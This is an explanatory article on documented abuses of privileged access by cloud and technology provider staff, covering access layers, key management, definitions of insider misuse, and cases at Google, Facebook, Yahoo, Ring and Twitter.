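# Documented abuses of privileged access by cloud and technology provider staff

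## What counts as an abuse of privileged access by provider staff?

Provider staff abuse privileged access when they use access given for their work for purposes outside it. Privileged access is the ability to read, change or delete systems or data in ways an ordinary user cannot. A provider here is any company that runs computing, storage or an online service for others, and its staff include contractors and people who recently left. Known cases since 2010 include staff who looked into users' private accounts, employees who passed users' details to a foreign government, support workers who took bribes, and engineers who deleted a company's systems after leaving it.

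Some of this access is hard to avoid. Google Cloud (2025) lists four situations in which its staff may open customer data: a customer asks for help, a system or tool fails, a government makes a legal demand, or Google investigates fraud, abuse or a security problem. Support tickets are the most common reason. When Google fired an engineer in 2010 for violating users' privacy, its head of engineering, Bill Coughran, conceded that "a limited number of people will always need to access these systems" (Prince, 2010).

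### The layers of access

Support tools are the layer closest to the customer. Support agents use them to look up accounts, and the provider decides how much they can see. Google Cloud says its customer-care workers get only low-sensitivity items, such as the name of a storage bucket. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says its support staff cannot reach customer data at all and work through roles that each customer can switch off. These are the providers' own accounts, and both are business clouds. Consumer services can give staff much wider access. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) against the home-camera company Ring, until 2017 every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open and download any customer's video, so an agent helping one customer could also watch videos from thousands of others.

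Site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep a service running, often have broad access to the production databases behind the support tools. These databases hold the service's live data, and SREs can reach it without a user's password. At Google, each program runs under its own identity, with cryptographic credentials for the data it needs. Generally, only the SREs responsible for a service can install or change programs under that identity, but anyone who can change a program can in principle make it fetch any data it has access to. Google therefore requires production code to be reviewed before it runs, which it says "reduces the potential" for one person to act alone. During outages, engineers use tools that open customer data directly, without waiting for the customer's approval, although the tools log each access and the reason for it.

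The holder of a cloud administration account can create, reconfigure and delete machines, storage and permissions, and so can destroy a customer's system without reading any of its data. The holder can also use the account to get into the system. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI models on protected hardware, assumes that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing groups of machines, keeps full privileges and can run commands even inside a protected virtual machine. That administrator may work for the provider or the customer, depending on who runs the cluster.

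A virtual machine is a software-defined computer, and several usually share one physical machine under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that the hypervisor ordinarily has complete read and write access to each virtual machine's memory and processor registers. It can also pause a virtual machine, copy its state or move it elsewhere. Anyone with enough privilege on the host machine has the same powers, and background checks and audits do not remove them. AWS says it has removed this access. Its documentation for the Nitro System, on which its virtual machines run, states that nobody can log in to a host or read a customer's memory, and that maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands. The claim is more believable because AWS also admits that the design has a drawback. Its engineers cannot debug certain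 rare faults where they occur and have to reproduce them on separate hardware with the customer's help.

Confidential computing addresses the same problem in the processor. AMD's version encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. It also lets the customer check which software the machine started with through "remote attestation", a report signed by the chip. It is unclear how well this shuts out the provider in practice. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined the commercial offerings and found that all the major clouds kept control of critical parts of the software that a customer has to trust. Some also intervened in the attestation process, so customers who relied on it had to trust the provider again. The technique doesn't protect against destruction either, since whoever runs the host can still switch off a virtual machine.

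The last form of privileged access is to the hardware itself. A technician standing at a server can remove a disk or, with specialised equipment, tap the line between processor and memory. Asad and colleagues, who work for a confidential-computing company, acknowledge that AMD's design relies on the cloud company, as owner of the building, not to attack the chips, even though it treats the same company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor. Researchers have demonstrated working physical attacks of this kind. The defences are mostly rules that people must follow. AWS, for example, grants entry to its data centres by zone and for a limited time, and says no storage device leaves until staff have destroyed or wiped it.

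### Why encryption does not keep staff out

Encrypting stored data protects it from someone who steals a disk. It protects much less against staff who access the data through the service, because the service decrypts data for any request it accepts as valid, so protection against them depends on who controls the keys.

*Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a range of arrangements for managing encryption keys. At one end, the provider creates and manages the keys, and the customer typically cannot even choose the type of encryption. At the other, the customer encrypts everything before uploading it and keeps the keys on its own premises, so a dishonest administrator at the provider would find only encrypted data. But the agencies note that this method is incompatible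 with nearly every cloud service. Most services other than plain storage need decrypted data to work; a provider cannot search documents it cannot read, for example.

As intermediate options, customers can manage their own keys inside the provider's key system or connect a key manager that someone else runs. Google Cloud can give customers a stated reason each time its systems use an externally held key, and customers can refuse. Arrangements like these let customers block access and keep a record of it, but the provider's computers still hold the data in readable form at some point, unless confidential computing protects it then too. Because encryption alone does not rule out insider access, NSA and CISA advise customers to ask a provider what it does to detect malicious administrators.

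### Purpose and authorisation

Most official definitions of an "insider" are too broad for deciding which cases count as abuse. NPSA, the British authority on personnel security, used to define an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, "legitimate access to an organisation's assets for unauthorised purposes". In May 2023 it widened the definition to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or knowledge, reasoning that careless people also do damage. The definitions in CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* and Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) are equally broad. This breadth suits security departments, which have to plan for every source of harm, but NPSA's older definition is better for identifying abuse because it depends on the person's purpose.

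VERIS, a shared vocabulary for recording security incidents, makes a similar distinction. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) gives a version that defines "misuse" as using entrusted resources or privileges contrary to the organisation's intent. Only someone the organisation trusts can commit misuse, and "error" and "hacking" are separate categories.

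A workable definition, then, is that provider staff abuse privileged access when they knowingly use access or inside knowledge from their job for a purpose outside the work the provider authorised. Curiosity about a former partner is enough, even without malice. It is still abuse if the system let them in, because a permission that nobody got round to removing is not an authorisation. In 2019, US prosecutors charged a Twitter employee with acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. SecureWorld (2019) reported from the indictment that a Twitter security engineer had told the FBI that the employee may have had "grandfathered access" to user information but had no legitimate business purpose for opening accounts.

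The same test excludes conduct the provider ordered. The FTC also accused Ring of having people review customers' videos to train algorithms without proper consent. If that is true, the company was at fault, and the workers who labelled the footage were doing their jobs.

Errors can do as much damage as sabotage. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian customer. Google operators had left one field blank in an internal tool when setting it up the year before, and the system had set it to expire after one year without warning them. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) states that the operators followed the company's control protocols. They used privileged access and destroyed a customer's system, but they were doing authorised work and did not know what the blank field would do.

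Whistleblowing is harder to separate from abuse, because a worker who copies files to expose wrongdoing is also doing something the employer did not authorise. However, a whistleblower reveals the organisation's own wrongdoing to people who can act on it, and takes little more than is needed to prove it. The law protects some of these disclosures. For example, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Someone who releases a mass of customers' records to the public fits the label much less well, whatever the motive.

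Outsiders who use stolen credentials fall outside the definition because no one entrusted them with access. The FTC's complaint describes spying by staff and, separately, attackers who used leaked or guessed customer passwords to compromise the devices of more than 55,000 US customers between January 2019 and March 2020. Cases are harder to classify when someone steals an employee's login, because the access log then records the employee's name. Google Cloud has its investigators determine whether an access was deliberate, accidental, the result of a bug, or the work of an attacker using a compromised employee's credentials. An employee who sold their password has committed an abuse, whereas one who was tricked into entering it on a fake login page has made a mistake.

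### Four kinds of case

The cases differ in what the person still held at the time, and that decides which safeguard could have helped.

- A current worker uses his or her own access: a Google SRE, by press accounts, read teenagers' chat transcripts and call logs before the company fired him in 2010, as Prince reported.
- A worker leaves and the access stays: an engineer who had resigned from Cisco months earlier deleted hundreds of its virtual machines in 2018, and later pleaded guilty.
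- A worker sells or lends access to an outsider: criminals bribed overseas support agents of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to steal customer data, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Why CISA's New Insider Threat Guidance Is a Call to Action*.
- A former worker has only knowledge left: a former AWS engineer took the bank Capital One's data from AWS storage in 2019, and how much the old job helped is in dispute.

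People who know a provider's systems but have no access to them are a borderline case. CISA would count them as insiders, since its definition covers anyone who "has or had" access or knowledge. VERIS lists former employees as external threats and would classify a break-in by one of them as hacking. The same case can therefore be included in or left out of a count of insider incidents, depending on the scheme used.

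### What the evidence can bear

Court records are the most reliable source, but how reliable they are depends on the stage of the case. An indictment sets out what prosecutors intend to prove. A guilty plea or a verdict establishes the elements of the offence, but prosecutors are often the only source for other details, such as why nobody had closed an account.

Regulators' complaints are often more detailed about the company's failings but weaker as proof. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law before it files one. It filed the Ring complaint together with an order the company had already agreed to, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

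Companies hold the logs and know the most about these incidents, but they also have the strongest interest in how the incidents are described. Google's 2010 statement confirmed the firing and a breach of "strict internal privacy policies". The details about the teenagers, the chats and the call records came from the news site Gawker, which also relied on an unnamed former site reliability engineer for its account of what such engineers could access. Providers' descriptions of their controls need similar care because they show what a system should do. For example, AWS writes of checks ensuring that "no security event could go undetected", but a list of detected events could not confirm that none were missed.

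Press reports vary most in reliability. They can reveal what a company would have kept quiet, but they can also claim more than their documents support. SecureWorld wrote that the Twitter engineer had called being an insider threat his greatest achievement, but in the message it quotes, he described himself as "very proud of my work with you". The article appeared days after the charges became public, before any trial.

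A larger gap in all four sources is that they include only misuse that someone noticed and made public. The FTC alleges that Ring had so little monitoring before February 2019 that it has "no idea" how many improper viewings there were. Google dismissed its engineer in July 2010 and confirmed the dismissal in September, after Gawker had published the story. Google Cloud's current procedure is to refer incidents to outside authorities or the police only "in extreme cases". No one can therefore calculate how common such abuse is. Nor can anyone rank providers by their number of known cases, because a company that keeps good logs and reports what it finds will appear in the record more often than one that does neither.

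## How have staff read users' private accounts for their own ends?

The best-known case of snooping by provider staff involved David Barksdale, a 27-year-old site reliability engineer at Google's office in Kirkland, Washington, in 2010. Google confirmed little beyond his dismissal. Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to Gawker, and no court has tested their claims.

### The Google case of 2010

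According to Gawker, Barksdale met the teenagers through a technology group in the Seattle area and spied on at least four of them, boys and girls, over several months. The privacy blog pogowasright.org (2010) reprinted the central passage in *Google engineer breached minors' privacy, accounts*, about a 15-year-old boy whom Barksdale had befriended. In the spring of 2010, the boy would not tell Barksdale his new girlfriend's name. Barksdale then allegedly went into the boy's call logs on Google Voice, Google's internet phone service, found the girl's name and number, and taunted the boy with threats to call her.

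Barksdale reportedly opened contact lists and chat transcripts as well. Fox News, citing Gawker, reported that when one teenager blocked him on Google's chat service, he removed the block himself. If so, he went beyond reading private data and overrode a control that the service gives users against unwanted contacts. Gawker also described him calling up a friend's email account, contacts, chats and call logs, along with other Gmail addresses that the friend had not thought were linked to the main one. A comment under bonch's Slashdot item, *Google Engineer Spied On Teen Users*, preserves that passage about the friend.

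Barksdale's motive is unclear. The Next Web's *Ex-Google Employee Dug Through Private Data And Harassed Teens* (2010) quotes one of Gawker's sources, who saw no strong sign of sexual predation, "just a lot of violating people's personal privacy". Brewster's *Google fires engineer for breaking privacy policy* relays another suggestion, that he wanted to show off to friends and colleagues. Barksdale confirmed to Gawker that he had lost his job but would not discuss the reason.

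Complaints from parents and children ended a Google engineer's snooping on users' emails. They told Google that he was using the data to harass them, according to The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails*. Google dismissed him in July but made no statement until 14 September, the day Gawker published its report.

Kincaid (2010), in *Google Confirms That It Fired Engineer For Breaking Internal Privacy Policies*, printed Google's statement in full and observed that it denied nothing in Gawker's report. However, Google would not confirm details for the Los Angeles Times' *Google fires employee for snooping on users*, or tell Brewster whether the allegations were true. A spokeswoman went slightly further, telling the Wall Street Journal that Barksdale had allegedly accessed information about several users who were minors, according to Fox Business' *Google Admits Firing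 Engineer Over Data Breach*. Fox News overstated this when it wrote that an official had "confirmed the report". Google confirmed only his dismissal, the breach of its privacy policies and the existence of an allegation about minors. The count of four and the claims about call logs, chats, unblocking and threats all rest on Gawker's sources.

SREs needed deep access to do their work. A former Google employee told Gawker that they went into the company's servers many times a day, often at odd hours, and that he or she had been looking at stored information "every hour I was awake". A blog post of the time, *Gawker Reports on Ex-Google Engineer Reportedly Showing his Unfettered Power to Teens*, quotes the passage at length. In it, the former employee explains that nobody might have noticed because Google did not closely monitor SREs for improper access, seeing them as experienced engineers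 whom it could trust. Barksdale's job did not require him to open the accounts of teenagers he knew. The safeguards against his doing so were a written policy, the criminal background checks that the Los Angeles Times found in Google's description of its hiring, and logs that few people read, if the former employee is right.

Coughran, Google's head of engineering, responded that the company was "significantly increasing the amount of time we spend auditing our logs". Gawker's *Four Questions Google Still Needs to Answer About Its Creepy Engineer* objected that Google was promising more of what had already failed. The objection is only partly fair, because if Google had hardly reviewed its SREs' access before, the case shows that unread logs don't work, not that auditing them doesn't. Gawker's publisher, Nick Denton, proposed a "double key", so that opening private data would take more than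 one employee. This is multi-party approval, which acts before harm is done. But it fits badly with the work the former employee described, since an engineer who enters the servers many times a day, sometimes at night, cannot wait for a colleague's consent each time.

In PRIVACY Forum's *Alleged Snooping at Teens' Data by Google Engineer* (2010), Lauren Weinstein, who ran a privacy mailing list, asked whether one person at Google could open users' data without authorisation for the specific case and without oversight by another employee. Coughran's statement left that unclear, and a spokesman refused to tell The Independent how many of Google's 20,000 employees could access customers' accounts. About ten years later, Google answered most of Weinstein's question in a statement to Vice for *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse*. It said it limited access to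 the people who needed it, required a justification, reviewed requests for sensitive data in several stages, and monitored for anomalies. Only Google could check how well those controls worked.

Google did not go to the police. An employee who was not authorised to speak told the Los Angeles Times that one of the families had asked the company not to, because the family wished to remain anonymous. Gawker replied that Google could have reported the cases of at least three other victims without exposing that family.

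Google also acknowledged that Barksdale was the second engineer it had dismissed for breaching users' privacy. The earlier case did not involve minors, and the company released no other details. That dismissal became public only because reporters were already asking about Barksdale. Kincaid still credited Google for admitting it. He told Fox News that Facebook had reportedly fired at least two people for looking at user data and had repeatedly refused to tell him directly how often this had happened.

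### Facebook

*An Ugly Truth*, a 2021 book by the New York Times reporters Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, reports that between January 2014 and August 2015 Facebook fired 52 people, about one every twelve days, for exploiting their access to user data.

Most of these staff were men looking up women they were interested in, and most did no more than look. *Why Facebook can never fix itself* (Hao, 2021) retells the book's opening scene, in which a Facebook engineer searches a woman's data, including her real-time location, to find out why she has stopped answering his messages. A few engineers also sought women out in person. Pixel Envy's *In a Period of Eighteen Months, Over Fifty Facebook Engineers Were Fired* quotes the book on an engineer who quarrelled with a woman during a holiday in Europe, tracked her to the hotel she had moved to, and confronted her there. Another learned from a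 woman's page that she often went to a park in San Francisco, and found her there with her friends before he had been on a date with her.

These engineers had faced almost no barrier to user data. Hao reports that every Facebook employee had access, whatever their job or seniority, and Newshub's *Facebook employees accessed user data to check up on women* (2021) gives the book's figure of 16,000 employees with access in 2015. The data included private messages and deleted photos, according to Fox Business' *Facebook reportedly fired 52 employees who were caught spying on users*. Some staff needed some of this data for legitimate purposes, which Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, later listed as fixing bugs, handling support problems and answering valid legal requests. But fixing a bug in one feature does not require access to every profile, and not all 16,000 employees were answering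 legal requests.

According to the book, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, designed the system that gave engineers this access and refused to change it as the company grew. He was reportedly upset to learn of the abuse and asked why no one had thought to tighten engineers' access. In a statement printed by Fox Business, Facebook did not dispute the number of dismissals. It said that it had fired every employee it had ever found improperly accessing data. It also said that it had strengthened training, detection and prevention since 2015 and was reducing engineers' need to see some kinds of data.

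The problem continued after those changes. In April 2018 Jackie Stokes, the founder of a security company, wrote on Twitter that a Facebook security engineer was using his position to stalk women online. Fortune (2018) reported that Stokes, who was not a victim herself, had established where the man worked by comparing his Tinder picture with his other public profiles. Facebook confirmed two days later that it had dismissed him, and The Washington Times (2018) reported that the company had learned of the claims after her tweet. Facebook did not name him, and what, if anything, he opened is not public.

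That week, former employees told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that other people had lost their jobs for similar conduct, some for stalking former partners. According to Boing Boing's *Facebook has repeatedly fired stalker employees, then covered it up* (2018), they also said that even contractors could see sensitive personal information, and that Facebook logged only some kinds of access. Facebook told Motherboard that strict technical controls kept employees to the data their jobs required. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the controls were strict in some systems and loose in others, which would be normal for a company of that size.

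### Yahoo

The evidence against Reyes Daniel Ruiz is much firmer, because he admitted what he did in court. Ruiz worked at Yahoo for more than ten years as a reliability engineer on products that included Yahoo Mail, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former Yahoo engineer pleads guilty to hacking 6,000+ user accounts* (2019). On 30 September 2019 he pleaded guilty to one count of computer intrusion. He admitted using his work access to get into about 6,000 accounts, mainly in search of sexual images and videos, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Yahoo Software Engineer Pleads Guilty To Using Work Access To Hack*. He also admitted that he targeted younger women, including friends and colleagues, and kept copies of the images and videos at home.

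Ruiz also compromised about 100 accounts outside Yahoo, at Apple's iCloud, Facebook, Gmail and Dropbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Account-Snooping Yahoo Engineer Escapes Jail Time*. Online services usually email a link to reset a forgotten password, so whoever controls a mailbox can take over the user's other accounts. The other companies' security had not failed in any ordinary sense. They relied on Yahoo to keep intruders out of its users' mailboxes, and Ruiz got in as a Yahoo employee.

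A mail engineer needs access to the systems that store and deliver mail, but not to users' passwords. The Yahoo engineer apparently could not read passwords directly, since he had to crack them. This barrier was stronger than any that Facebook's engineers faced, but with his skills and internal access he got past it thousands of times. The public documents do not explain which internal system made this possible or why no alarm went off earlier.

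The sources also leave the dates uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine puts the account break-ins between 2012 and 2015. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2020) gives 20 June 2018 as the end of the offence. Both could be right, if Ruiz did most of the cracking in the earlier years and kept using what he had obtained. On 21 June 2018 other engineers noticed suspicious activity. Ruiz left work early and began to destroy the evidence.

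Because Ruiz destroyed the drive, investigators could identify only 3,137 of the roughly 6,000 account holders. Nearly half of the victims could therefore not be told individually that a stranger, or in some cases a friend, had gone through their mail. The size of the collection is known only from Ruiz's own estimate. He put it at two terabytes, including between 1,000 and 4,000 private images and videos, according to a prosecution memo to the court. Slashdot's *Former Yahoo Engineer Who Infiltrated 6,000 Accounts Avoids Jail* quotes the memo and the defence's argument that he had shared nothing and had owned up quickly.

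The court sentenced him in June 2020 to five years' probation with a year of home detention. According to Slashdot's item, the news site Gizmodo reported in October 2019, within weeks of his guilty plea, that he was working for a company that sells single sign-on technology, which lets people use one login for many services.

### Ring

According to the FTC's complaint, Ring gave its whole workforce access to users' footage, stored the recordings unencrypted, and put no limit on downloading them until July 2017. Its handbook prohibited misuse, and employees signed an agreement to the same effect, but the company gave no training in privacy or data security before May 2018.

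In the worst incident in the complaint, a male employee allegedly viewed thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 female customers and colleagues between June and August 2017. He looked for cameras whose names suggested a private room, such as "Master Bedroom", and often watched for an hour or more a day. A female co-worker found out and told her supervisor, who at first dismissed the report, saying it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor took it further only after noticing that all the videos the man watched were of "pretty girls". Ring then examined part of his activity and fired him.

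The supervisor's first reaction may well have been correct as a description of the job, since engineers did open a lot of accounts. A monitor that counted accounts opened per day might not have flagged this man, just as an SRE who connects to Google's servers at three in the morning appears to be doing normal work. The sign of abuse was in which recordings he chose, and someone had to look at those choices to see it.

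Ring tightened its rules in stages, and the FTC alleges that abuse continued after the early changes. From September 2017 support agents needed a customer's consent to watch a video, but hundreds of other employees and contractors kept full access. In January 2018 a male employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watched her stored recordings. In February 2018 Ring limited engineers to videos they had a business need to view. That same month a contractor in Ukraine built an unauthorised route into Ring's services to try to reach customer videos, and in May an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about the customer's recordings. Enforcing the business-need rule required checking that the need was real, but the FTC says Ring lacked the monitoring to do this until February 2019, when it also began to require customer consent before most employees and contractors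 could watch a video.

Ring learned of another case only in August 2020, when a whistleblower alleged that between March 2018 and September 2019 an employee had given Ring cameras to numerous people, watched their videos without their knowledge, and taken copies when he left. The complaint does not explain how he got the recordings. Because he supplied the cameras himself, he may have had access that tighter rules on customer accounts would not have blocked.

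Ring neither admitted nor denied the allegations, The Record reported. It settled for $5.8 million, which the FTC said would go to customer refunds. The settlement also required Ring to delete customer videos obtained before 2018 and to tell the FTC about any future unauthorised access. Amazon bought Ring in February 2018, after the worst incident but before several others. According to the FTC, Ring was improving its security that month to make itself more attractive to buyers.

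### Uber and others

Uber is a familiar example, but there is much less evidence for it here. Its internal tool, "God View", showed where its cars and customers were. Someone handling a problem with a live trip has good reason to see that trip on a map, but most other employees do not. In a second article on staff snooping, Fortune (2018) said that Uber under its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, was "not at all" vigilant about keeping its own employees away from private information. The article gave no incident, date or number, so it supports little more than a judgement about the company's culture. Vice has also reported that some employees at Snapchat and MySpace used their access to stalk or spy on people.

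### What the cases have in common

The 2010 case was unusual for the age of the victims and for how openly Barksdale seems to have used what he found, but it was otherwise ordinary. These workers mostly went after people they knew or wanted to know: teenagers from a local club, women they were dating, colleagues and friends. Even Ruiz, with his 6,000 accounts, had friends and co-workers among his targets. A criminal who breaks in from outside tends to go where there is money or an easy way in. The workers' personal interest in their victims makes the harm worse. The Facebook engineer turned up at the hotel, while a stranger who reads someone's chats may never act on them.

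Some of these jobs required more access to user data than others. A site reliability engineer needed a good deal of it. But a Ring engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera had no use for footage of bedrooms, as the FTC points out, and Facebook gave its whole workforce access to user data. At both companies, cutting back permissions would have removed much of the opportunity for abuse with little effect on the work. It would have removed less at Google and Yahoo, because some engineers there need access to the systems that hold people's mail.

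Each of these companies had forbidden the conduct or fired people for it, but dismissals do not seem to have deterred other employees much. Facebook fired someone about every twelve days for twenty months. Perhaps it kept the dismissals so quiet that other employees never heard of them, or perhaps employees thought, with some reason, that they would not be caught.

### Can anyone estimate a rate?

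Figures from two companies allow rough estimates of how often staff are dismissed. Facebook's 52 dismissals, among 16,000 people with access, come to roughly one in 500 a year. Google dismissed 36 people in 2020 for security-related matters of all kinds, according to an internal document obtained by Vice. The person who supplied the document said there had been 26 dismissals in 2019 and 18 in 2018. CPO Magazine's *Leaked Documents Indicate Google Fired Dozens for Data Misuse* compared these figures with a workforce of about 100,000 and calculated a rate of 0.04 per cent a year.

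That second percentage does not measure snooping on users. Of the allegations against Google staff in 2020, 86 per cent included the mishandling of confidential information, such as passing internal documents to outsiders. Only 10 per cent concerned misuse of systems, down from 13 per cent the year before, and that category includes reading or deleting the data of either users or employees. Google's spokesperson confirmed the dismissals to The Hill, and GigaLaw's *Google Fires Dozens of Employees for Misusing Access to Tools, Data* quotes the company's explanation that they mostly involved corporate information. If dismissals followed the same proportions as allegations, which nobody outside Google can verify, about four people lost their jobs in 2020 for misusing systems. That would be one employee in some 28,000, less than a fiftieth of Facebook's rate.

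Several differences besides the character of their engineers could explain the fiftyfold gap between Facebook's figure and Google's. Facebook let all its engineers open users' accounts, while Google by then required a justification. The Facebook figure is divided by the number of staff with access, and the Google figure by the whole workforce, most of whom may have had no way to open a user's account. One company may also have looked harder for abuse than the other. Stamos reportedly warned that hundreds of other offenders at Facebook might have escaped notice, and if he was right, the true rate there was several times what the dismissals suggest. Each figure is best read as a minimum for one company in one period, and the more recent is from 2020.

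A rate of abuse per employee would in any case tell users little about their own risk, because one employee can spy on many people. The man at Ring watched at least 81 women in three months. Ruiz got into about 6,000 accounts at Yahoo, where a single offender among thousands of staff would have been a very low rate.

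## How did Saudi Arabia obtain Twitter users' data through employees?

According to US prosecutors, Saudi Arabia obtained private details of Twitter users in 2014 and 2015 by cultivating two of the company's employees. A jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, in August 2022. The other, Ali Alzabarah, left for Saudi Arabia in December 2015 and has not stood trial, so the case against him remains an allegation. Prosecutors say the two men acted for a government that wanted to identify its critics, unlike the staff at Google, Facebook and Yahoo, who snooped for their own purposes.

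The details included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify an internet connection. Any of these can help identify someone who tweets anonymously. Saudi Arabia also had a lawful way to request them. US law lets a provider give user data to a government if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and Twitter granted several such "emergency disclosure requests" from Saudi law enforcement in 2015. Mocking the royal family would not meet that standard. Wu (2019), an FBI agent, notes in *Criminal Complaint* that between May and October 2015 Saudi Arabia made no emergency request about the critic whose account both men repeatedly opened.

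### Ahmad Abouammo

Twitter hired Abouammo in November 2013 as a media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. He brought influential people onto the service and dealt with their requests. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia. In June 2014 he arranged a tour of the San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), the visitors included Bader Binasaker, the "right-hand-man" of Mohammed bin Salman, who is now crown prince. Binasaker also ran the prince's foundation, MiSK.

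Binasaker's first requests were ordinary. He asked Twitter to verify the prince's account, and an employee of MiSK reported an account impersonating the prince. It was Abouammo's job to pass on such requests, and a colleague reading these emails would have found little to object to. By the time Binasaker wanted something improper, the two men had been in contact for months.

In November 2014 a second Saudi contact, Ahmed Almutairi, asked Abouammo for an "urgent meeting". Almutairi ran a social media company that worked for the royal family, and prosecutors describe him as the go-between. On 5 December Abouammo met Binasaker in London and received a Hublot watch from him, which Abouammo later tried to sell online for $42,000. Abouammo did not report the watch to Twitter, which required staff to report any gift worth more than $100. At the meeting, the two men also discussed @mujtahidd, an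 anonymous account with more than a million followers that tweeted about alleged corruption in the royal family.

A week after the London meeting, Abouammo looked up @mujtahidd in Profile Viewer, an internal Twitter tool that shows a user's recent activity, email address, phone number and IP address when an employee enters the username. Twitter's logs show that he opened the account on 12 December, on 5 and 27 January, and on four days in February 2015. On 17 January Binasaker emailed him a dossier accusing @mujtahidd of breaking Saudi law, with the words "as we discussed in london". The first two lookups came before that email, so if Binasaker prompted them, he must have done it in London or by phone.

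Abouammo also viewed the email address of a second account, @HSANATT, which Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official. This lookup is more ambiguous on its own because his work included complaints about impersonators. But he had less reason to need the owner's contact details when the account was already suspended.

Three payments of $100,000 followed. Binasaker wired the first on 13 February 2015 to a bank account in Lebanon that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Abouammo then moved part of the money to the United States, mostly in sums of about $10,000 that he labelled "family fund". The second reached the same account in July, with an apology from Binasaker for the delay. In January 2016, the third went to a consulting company that Abouammo had set up.

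Abouammo had resigned from Twitter on 22 May 2015, so two of the three payments came after he had lost his access. He later told the FBI that "mounting pressure" from Saudi contacts was one reason he left, but when the July payment arrived, he asked Binasaker, "Need anything from Twitter?" According to the Justice Department's *Defendant Information Relative to a Criminal Action*, a charging document of April 2020, he kept forwarding Binasaker's requests to former colleagues until at least March 2016, although Twitter staff had asked that Saudi officials write to the company directly.

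### What the jury could and could not know

Investigators never recovered a message in which Abouammo passed on what he had seen. He and Binasaker used WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The trial judge, Edward Chen, acknowledged in an order that the Ninth Circuit later quoted that there was "no direct evidence" of Abouammo conveying the information, but "a significant amount of circumstantial evidence". Abouammo had looked up the accounts Binasaker complained about, was often in touch with him, and took his money. He also admitted to the FBI that Binasaker had pressed him to open @mujtahidd. In March 2015, the day after they spoke by phone, he wrote to Binasaker that "proactive and reactively we will delete evil my brother".

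The defence argued that Profile Viewer showed contact details to anyone who used it to view an account, so the logs could not prove that Abouammo had read them. It also argued that wealthy Saudis gave presents freely. A woman who worked with MiSK through a US-Saudi business council had received $20,000 from it when she became a US citizen. The defence said Abouammo might have introduced Alzabarah to Saudi contacts as a favour to a colleague who wanted a job in Saudi Arabia. Chen found the conspiracy charge "somewhat of a close call" but let the verdict stand.

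The first payment, of $100,000, is the hardest to explain innocently because it arrived more than three months before Abouammo resigned from Twitter, in the same month that he looked up both accounts. But he told the FBI that Binasaker had paid him $100,000 for consulting, after he left the company. He also said that the watch was "plasticky" and worth about $500. When the agents asked for proof of the consulting work, he went upstairs and made an invoice while they waited.

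The jury acquitted Abouammo on five fraud counts and convicted him on six others, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. An appeals court has since set aside his 42-month sentence. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had brought the false-invoice charge in the wrong place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026).

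### Ali Alzabarah

Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, came to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship and joined Twitter in August 2013 as a site reliability engineer. Abouammo told the FBI that he had introduced Alzabarah to Binasaker and felt bad about it. In February 2015 Alzabarah spoke to Almutairi by phone, had dinner with him and sent him his CV. Almutairi posted a photograph of the two of them and remarked that Alzabarah was the only Saudi working at Twitter.

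On 14 May, when Binasaker was visiting Washington with a Saudi delegation, Alzabarah flew there from San Francisco and stayed for less than 12 hours. He had told his wife he was going at the request of a royal family member's private office. According to Wu, he spent most of the day at a house in Virginia leased by a Saudi embassy employee.

A week later he allegedly began accessing users' accounts, having not looked at any user's private data since February. He accessed a single account, @mujtahidd, on 21 May, the day before Abouammo left Twitter, and talked with Almutairi on the phone for about 21 minutes that evening. The charging papers call the account "Twitter User-1", but Chen's order gives its name. He returned to it on at least eight more days by the end of September.

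Wu alleges that Alzabarah opened the data of more than 6,000 users without authorisation between 21 May and 18 November 2015. He allegedly opened the data of roughly 5,502 of them in under 12 hours on 14 June, the day of a seven-minute call with Binasaker. He may have done this by running bulk searches in Twitter's internal databases. It is unclear what he was looking for, or whether he read more than a few of the results. In its April 2020 charging document, the Justice Department cited "dozens" of users over the whole period, rather than 6,000, and separately cited hundreds whom he looked up from Saudi Arabia in July 2015.

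The smaller, targeted lookups are better evidence of spying. At least 33 of the usernames he looked up also appeared in emergency requests that Saudi law enforcement sent at about the same time. On 29 May he allegedly looked up two accounts within an hour, between phone calls with Binasaker. Later that day, Saudi Arabia sent Twitter emergency requests about both accounts, and Twitter granted them.

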